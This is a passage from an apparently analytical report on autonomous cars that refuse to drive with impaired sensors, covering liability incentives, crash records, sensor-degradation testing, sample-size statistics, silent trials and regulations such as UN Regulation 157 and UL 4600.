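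Making the manufacturer pay for every refusal would create another problem, because an owner who gets a free taxi each time has little reason to clean his camera. The manufacturer could instead pay the 5 units only when an inspection finds that the camera was clear after all. Refusing then costs it 5(1 − *p*) on average, and it will refuse when:

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

That is very close to the right threshold, and an owner whose camera really was blocked gets nothing. The inspector should be independent, since a manufacturer would save money each time its own workshop reported dirt.

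Liability also affects what manufacturers build. Suppose a better lens washer costs $150 and prevents $400 of crash harm over the life of a car. A manufacturer that pays for every crash will install it. If owners pay 90% of the cost of crashes, the manufacturer saves only $40 and will leave it out unless buyers are willing to pay more for it. Well-informed buyers would pay more, but few people can compare cars by how often their cameras get dirty. Insurers could make that comparison for them by charging less to insure cars with good washers.

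These calculations leave out some pressures on manufacturers and owners. A manufacturer that pays no damages can still face a recall, an investigation or bad publicity after a death. An owner who pays no damages can still be hurt in his own car, though not when he sends it out empty. Nobody has measured how much liability rules change real refusal thresholds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

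### When the car detected the neglect and drove anyway

American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L*. With the earlier harm estimates, the manufacturer would be at fault for letting a commuter travel despite a 32% camera alarm. It would not be at fault if the commuter's alarm were 3%, or if it let a family flee the more distant wildfire despite a 32% alarm.

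The owner was at fault too, because wiping a lens takes a minute and the car had twice prompted him to do it. His negligence doesn't excuse the manufacturer's, since the company could still have prevented the crash after he failed to act.

The manufacturer of a driverless car supplies the software that drives it and controls whether it sets off. California's rule on updates already relies on that control. One could object that ordinary carmakers aren't blamed when a driver lets his tyres go bald, even though they know some drivers will, but they have no part in the trip and can't prevent it.

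A more serious worry is that this would punish manufacturers for good self-diagnosis. A car that never checks its camera for dirt leaves no evidence that anybody knew the camera was dirty, so a company afraid of lawsuits might prefer not to check. Courts can prevent this by considering what a reasonable manufacturer's car would have detected, as well as what this car did detect. A company that left out an inexpensive and reliable test would then be no better off than one that ignored the result.

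A workshop may also share the blame. Wyatt describes *Lommatzsch v. Tesla*, in which a woman whose Tesla hit stopped cars sued both the company and a service centre that had replaced one of the car's sensors. If her allegations were right, an owner can have maintenance done and still end up with a badly maintained car.

### Records that could settle the case

California requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. That could show whether the camera missed the cyclist. It wouldn't show how long the lens had been dirty or whether anyone had told the owner. A court would need a longer history:

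| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What maintenance was due? | The manual and the software version in force that day |
| Did the owner know? | Each notice, when it arrived and who opened it |
| Could he get the work done? | Workshop appointments and parts on order |
| What had the car detected? | Self-test results, and a picture from each camera at the start of the trip |
| Why did the car drive? | The estimated probability of a fault, the threshold and any override |
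| Was the last repair sound? | The workshop's measurements before and after it |
| Did the neglect cause the crash? | Data from all the sensors before the impact |

The picture from the start of the trip matters because a crash can smear a lens or knock a camera out of line, so a later inspection may find damage that wasn't there before. To test whether neglect caused the crash, engineers can replay the recorded scene with the camera error corrected. If the car still hits the cyclist in the replay, the misalignment probably wasn't the cause. This test would settle many cases like Consumer Watchdog's muddy sensor. It is less reliable when mud hid part of the view, because engineers have to reconstruct the hidden part from the other sensors.

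Three years may be too short to keep the data. In Britain an injured adult usually has three years to sue. If the cyclist sues at the end of that time and settles a year later, the car's insurer then has two years to claim against the manufacturer, so that claim could begin six years after the crash.

The manufacturer usually holds most of these records, although it may be a defendant. California reduces this problem by requiring crash data to be in a read-only format that an external device can download. Germany requires the vehicle's keeper to store data, including the software version and the results of system monitoring. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply.

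California's public reports on system failures won't supply the missing information, because manufacturers of privately owned cars may leave out the time, the place and the vehicle's identification number. This protects owners' privacy, but it means the owner of the example car should be able to download his own maintenance history, and should do so before he sells the car or sends it for repair after a crash.

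## Testing the refusal before and after release

Crash records can show that a car should have refused a trip, but only after the crash. A manufacturer can find many such mistakes earlier by deliberately damaging its own cars and checking whether they refuse to drive. It also has to test undamaged cars, because a car that refused every trip would pass any test that used only damaged ones.

### The test procedure

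1. List the impairments. The component table supplies most of them. Add causes that affect several parts at once, such as road salt, and harmless conditions that resemble faults, such as a wet lens.
2. Create each impairment physically where possible. For the example car, technicians can smear dirt on the lens or turn the camera by one degree.
3. Inject the faults that technicians can't create by hand. *Fault injection* means feeding a system false signals or data, for example by flipping a bit in the computer's memory.
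4. Set at least three severities for each impairment, including one just below the limit for restricting or refusing and one just above it.
5. Run each impairment alone, then run the combinations that a neglected car is likely to have.
6. Mix in starts with sound cars, in random order.
7. Score every run for whether the car detected the impairment, how long it took and whether it chose the right response. On sound cars, count the false refusals.

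Testers should write down the correct response before each run, or they may excuse whatever the car does. A car fails if it detects a blocked camera and drives anyway, or if it stops in a motorway lane because of a worn washer pump. Testers should also measure the time from when the impairment begins to when the car acts, much as NHTSA asked Tesla for the intervals between an obstruction appearing, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert.

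Fault injection is quick and repeatable, but it can bypass part of the system. If technicians blur the picture after it leaves the camera, they test the driving software but not the washer, and the camera's self-check will correctly find nothing wrong. They also need to run some physical tests of the same impairment to confirm that the injected version behaves like the real one.

An independent assessor should also prepare samples that the manufacturer's engineers never see. Otherwise the engineers can tune the software, perhaps unintentionally, to recognise the particular patches of mud in the test.

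### A US study of damaged sensors

Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues carried out much of this procedure for NHTSA at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and reported it in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025). They studied lasting damage to cameras, radars and laser scanners, and left out rain and lighting because those are temporary.

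They first looked for damaged parts in repair shops and junkyards. They found some, including a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it, but not enough variety for a full set of tests. So they made their own samples on plastic panels that they could slide in front of any sensor. They tested extreme versions first, with the sensors stationary and targets 20 to 60 metres away. Then they chose five kinds of damage for the cameras and laser scanners and five for the radars, and made low, medium and high levels of each. The table gives some examples.

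| Sample | Low, medium and high levels | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandblasted acrylic, for heavy pitting and scratches | 1, 5 and 10 passes | At the high level, one laser scanner's returns from a car 13 metres away fell from 2,050 points to 62 |
| Shellac on acrylic | 3, 6 and 12 coats | At every level, the camera failed to identify the target car in three of four driving tests |
| Blacktop sealant, in front of a radar | About 3, 5 and 6 mm thick | The medium and high levels disabled one car's emergency braking |
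| Steel-reinforced epoxy, in front of a radar | About 2, 3 and 5 mm thick | Even the low level disabled the same car's emergency braking |

For the moving tests, the researchers mounted the sensors on the roof of a Chevrolet Impala and drove it towards, away from and past an identical car. Satellite positioning recorded where both cars were to within about 10 centimetres. Finally, they put the samples on three production cars with driver assistance.

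Shellac, sandblasting and green tint impaired the production cars' detection of lane lines the most. The steel-reinforced epoxy, the blacktop and a mixture of body filler and metal mesh that imitated a bad bumper repair impaired radar the most. An owner can see a scratched windscreen, but a bad repair or packed dirt behind a bumper is usually hidden, so he depends on the car to report it.

The same damage affected the three cars differently. With its radar covered and its camera clear, each car drove at 25 mph towards a soft dummy car. One failed to warn or brake with six of the 14 samples tried on it. The other two braked every time, probably because they could rely on their cameras. A manufacturer therefore can't use another company's results, even for the same kind of dirt.

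The cars' self-diagnosis varied too. With the thickest epoxy layer, the car that had failed to brake took about 15 minutes of testing to report a problem, although two thinner layers had already disabled its braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 12.5 kilometres in that time. Another car gave error messages while its braking still worked, and the third never gave any. Something was covering the second car's radar, so its messages weren't exactly wrong, but refusing to operate because of them might have been unnecessary.

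In these experiments, heavier damage didn't always impair detection more. Three and six coats of shellac confused one car's lane detection more than 12 did, perhaps because the thicker sample had fewer air bubbles. Testers should therefore grade severity by its measured effect, such as lost detection range, and should test the worst level even if a milder one has already caused a failure. They should also test the undamaged car. With a clean camera, one car failed to detect the left lane line about 60% of the time, and without that figure the researchers might have blamed the samples.

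The study also has gaps that matter for the example car. Stowe and colleagues dropped the pedestrian target after the early tests because it reflected so little of the laser scanners' light. That made their work manageable, but a test of a refusal should keep the targets that are hardest to detect, since they represent the people an impaired car is most likely to hit. The researchers also moved a camera from one sedan to another without recalibrating it, which left it tilted by a few degrees. The tilted camera detected a parked car later and misplaced it by a few metres. They didn't test whether a production car would detect such a misalignment.

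### How many runs are enough

Suppose a car detects a dirty lens 99% of the time. The chance that it detects 299 dirty lenses in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A car with a lower detection rate would be even less likely to do so. So if a car does detect 299 in a row, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of dirty lenses.

False refusals work the same way. If a car wrongly refuses one sound start in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 sound starts without a refusal is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is also just under 5%. In general, if *q* is the highest acceptable error rate, the number of error-free runs needed is:

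*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no errors | Runs needed if the plan allows one error |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Detects at least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| False refusals rarer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

The manufacturer has to choose a column before the test starts. If it extends the test only after seeing a miss, a bad car gets another chance to pass, and the 95% figure no longer holds.

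These targets are reasonable for a private car. An owner who makes two trips a day would face a false refusal about once every 16 months. If 1% of trips start with a blocked camera, about 91% of refusals would be correct, compared with 32% of the alarms in the earlier example. In a well-maintained fleet where one trip in 1,000 starts with a blocked camera, only about half of refusals would be correct.

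A car that just meets its target will nearly always fail the test. A car that detects 99.5% of dirty lenses has a 22% chance of detecting all 299 in the test. A car needs to detect 99.9% to have about a three in four chance of passing.

If a car brakes correctly in a single run, that shows at 95% confidence only that it would do so more than 5% of the time. Stowe and colleagues ran one lane-detection test for each sample on each car, which is enough to reveal a weakness but not to establish that a car is reliable.

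### What the numbers leave out

The 299 detections support a claim only about the kind of impairment in the sample. If 290 of the runs use dirty lenses and nine use misaligned cameras, a perfect score shows only that the car detects at least 72% of misalignments. The runs also have to differ from one another, because putting the same muddy panel in front of the camera 299 times tests only one patch of mud.

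Test starts in sound cars need variety for the same reason. Suppose 5% of cars have a slightly different camera housing that causes false refusals. If the manufacturer tests ten cars with 300 starts each, there is a 60% chance that none has that housing. If it tests 100 cars with 30 starts each, the chance is below 1%.

Full testing quickly becomes impractical when impairments can combine. With three severities each of dirt, misalignment and computer errors, the example car has 63 possible combinations, including those with only one impairment. Testing each one 299 times would take 18,837 runs, or about 39 working weeks at five minutes a run. A manufacturer could simulate most of the combinations and do all 299 physical runs only for the most likely or most dangerous ones.

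Slow wear is even harder to reproduce in a test. Fine scratches, salt, sunlight and careless wiping degrade the lens on a real car over years, while a sandblaster damages one in minutes. In the research they reviewed, Stowe and colleagues found no established way to speed up the degradation of these sensors. Placing a panel in front of the camera also introduces the haze all at once, so the test can't show whether the software would come to treat a gradual haze as normal.

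Manufacturers can partly solve this by testing with lenses from cars that owners have driven for five or ten years. They can also replay a long series of recordings to the software, adding slightly more haze each time. This tests whether the software adapts to the damage, though somebody still has to guess what the haze should look like.

### Testing what people do

The owner also has to understand the refusal. A basic test would put people who have never used the car into one that refuses to leave, then ask them what is wrong and what they can do about it. The group should include people borrowing the car, since the owner's daughter may have to deal with a refusal. At least 96 of 100 people would have to answer correctly to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of people understand the message.

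Owners may understand a notice and still not act on it. To learn whether they get the fault repaired, a manufacturer needs a trial lasting months that randomly assigns owners different notices or escalation schedules and measures how many days each owner takes. It should recruit people who are already late with their servicing, because volunteers who like cars would probably fix the fault whatever the notice said.

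Overuse of the override is difficult to study in a laboratory, because a participant with nowhere to go has no reason to lie about an emergency. A field trial can count false claims, but it will include very few true ones. Suppose 200 owners each make two trips a day for six months, or about 73,000 trips in total. If one trip in 1,000 is an emergency and the car refuses one in 100, fewer than one emergency would coincide with a refusal on average.

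The trial can still help show whether false emergency claims are too common. With a 32% alarm, allowing a slow trip on the passenger's word does more good than harm if at least 6% of emergency claims are true. If one trip in 1,000 is an emergency, that requires owners to make false claims on no more than about 1.7% of ordinary refused trips. The trial would produce about 730 refusals, so more than about 12 false claims would be a reason to ask for better evidence of an emergency.

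### Silent trials

In a silent trial, cars on the road run the refusal software and record what it would have done, but the software can't stop them. A thousand cars making two trips a day produce 2,000 starts daily, in dirt and weather that no test track can match. The trial should last at least a year, because low winter sun and summer insects cause different problems.

The manufacturer has to inspect cars to learn which recorded refusals were right. It also has to look for missed faults among starts that raised no alarm. In the earlier example, only about one in 1,900 starts without an alarm had a blocked camera, so finding these faults by inspecting cars at random would be very slow. Checking stored pictures from the start of each trip would be faster, but pictures can't reveal every fault.

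A silent trial can easily count the same fault many times because nobody knows to fix it. One dirty camera may generate 60 recorded refusals in a month, whereas a real refusal would eventually lead somebody to clean the lens. The manufacturer should therefore count faults as well as starts.

It is also an ethical problem if the software detects a dangerous fault and the manufacturer lets the car drive for the sake of the trial, because this puts others, such as cyclists, at risk. The safest approach is to keep an existing refusal rule active and silently test only a proposed stricter one. The manufacturer could also use cars with trained drivers, but staff usually maintain these cars, so the trial would reveal little about neglect.

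A silent trial can't show how owners would respond to a refusal, since they never experience one. Even if the software is right every time, owners might tape over a sensor or go back to an older car. Testing for this requires a trial in which the car really refuses.

### What existing rules require

The United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157, cover some of these tests. They allow testers to induce errors to check the system's self-tests. On a track, testers must confirm that the system detects road users at least as far away as the manufacturer declares. For a top speed of 130 km/h, that distance must be at least 150 metres.

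The regulation is weaker on neglect. The approval authority has to simulate a fault in at least one unit, but it "shall not check" how the system reacts when several units fail at once. The official fault test therefore does not cover the example car, which has a misaligned camera and a faulty computer, and its manufacturer would have to test that combination voluntarily.

The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below the minimum during the system's lifetime. The requirement is good but hard to check when there is no established method of ageing sensors quickly. An authority could ask for measurements from old cars as they become available.

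UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for evaluating autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is acceptably safe. The standard covers the product's whole life, including maintenance, but doesn't set pass marks such as 299 detections. A manufacturer whose argument assumes that owners will clean their cameras should have evidence that they do, and should keep measuring whether they still do. This approach suits new technology better than a fixed list of tests, but a weak assessor may accept a well-written argument with little evidence behind it.

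### Periodic inspections

Many countries require regular inspections of cars already on the road, and these could catch faults that a car's self-diagnosis misses. The rules for automated cars are unfinished. In May 2026, a UN working group confirmed that the inspection provisions in at least 20 UN regulations are incomplete, inconsistent and sometimes outdated (GlobalAutoRegs, *PTI informal group report to WP.29*, 2026). Its work on inspecting driverless vehicles runs until 2027, and it plans to start by amending two or three regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, *PTI*, 2026).

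GlobalAutoRegs' *Provisions for periodical technical inspections of automated/autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises one proposal before the group, which would give inspectors access to a car's status and fault information, along with functional tests that have set limits. Qualified inspectors would use standard equipment and wouldn't take the car apart. Regulation 157 already requires manufacturers to document how an inspector can check the system's status, and to make its software version and failure warnings readable through the car's diagnostic port.

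Reading stored faults is not enough, because a car doesn't store faults it fails to detect. Rohde & Schwarz's *ADAS periodic technical inspection* describes a fuller inspection with a visual check, a software check, simulated radar signals and a test of how well the functions work. The company sells test equipment, so it has an interest in longer inspections, but simulated signals would reveal a radar that has lost range without storing a fault.

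Inspectors could test the refusal by placing a standard smeared panel over the front camera and trying to start a trip. The car should refuse, then drive once the panel is removed. This would take a few minutes and would also catch an owner who has disabled the car's camera check. But an annual inspection can't detect a camera knocked out of line the next day, and an owner who ignores notices may skip the inspection as well.

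### Monitoring after a software update

A software update can change how well a car detects a dirty lens or drives with one. Regulation 157 requires a software identifier that links each version to its approval. It also requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents on the road, correct the problems they find and report critical incidents to the authorities.

A rise in false refusals is easy to detect. Suppose 10,000 cars make 20,000 starts a day and wrongly refuse ten of them. If an update doubles the rate, the manufacturer will see about 20 the next day, a count that would occur by chance less than once in 200 days at the old rate. The manufacturer could release the update to a small share of its cars first and compare them with the rest, so that a bad version strands fewer people.

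A rise in missed faults is more dangerous than a rise in unnecessary refusals and much harder to detect, because the car refuses less often, owners complain less, and the update looks like an improvement. Before each release, the manufacturer should therefore replay all its recordings from impaired cars and repeat some of the physical tests. It should also add new recordings regularly, because engineers who keep correcting the software against the same ones will eventually fit it to those particular recordings.

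### A pass-or-fail sheet for the example car

The sheet below applies to the example car's design, and its limits are illustrative. The trips are ordinary commutes unless otherwise noted in the table, and the impairments are severe enough that the car should refuse to operate.

| Test | Runs | The car passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty front lens | 299 different patterns of dirt | It detects every one in the driveway, and refuses unless washing clears the lens |
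| Front camera turned by one degree | 299 starts, with varied directions and surroundings | It detects every one before going faster than walking pace, then refuses to continue |
| Errors injected into the driving computer | 299 different errors | The supervising processor reports every one, and a restart doesn't end the refusal |
| All three faults together | 299 combinations | It refuses every trip |
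| No fault, including wet lenses and low sun | 3,000 starts across at least 100 cars | It never refuses |
| Fault that begins on a motorway | 59, on a track and in simulation | It always reaches a suitable stopping place if one is within its remaining ability |
| Emergency override | Every case in the override rule | It makes a slow trip when the evidence is good enough, refuses when it isn't, and locks again on arrival |
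| Repair | 59 proper repairs and 59 false service records | It drives after every proper repair and after none of the false records |
| People who have never used the car | 100 | At least 96 can name the fault and the next step |
| Software update | The full set of recordings, plus new samples | It misses no fault that the previous version detected |

The car has to pass every row, since a clear message doesn't make up for a missed fault. The first four rows take 1,196 runs and the fifth takes 3,000. At five minutes each, the runs take about 350 hours. A manufacturer with five cars each running 40 hours a week could finish them in under two weeks, plus the time to rotate the other cars through the sound starts. The car that detected its dirty camera but still drove its owner to work and hit the cyclist would fail the first row.
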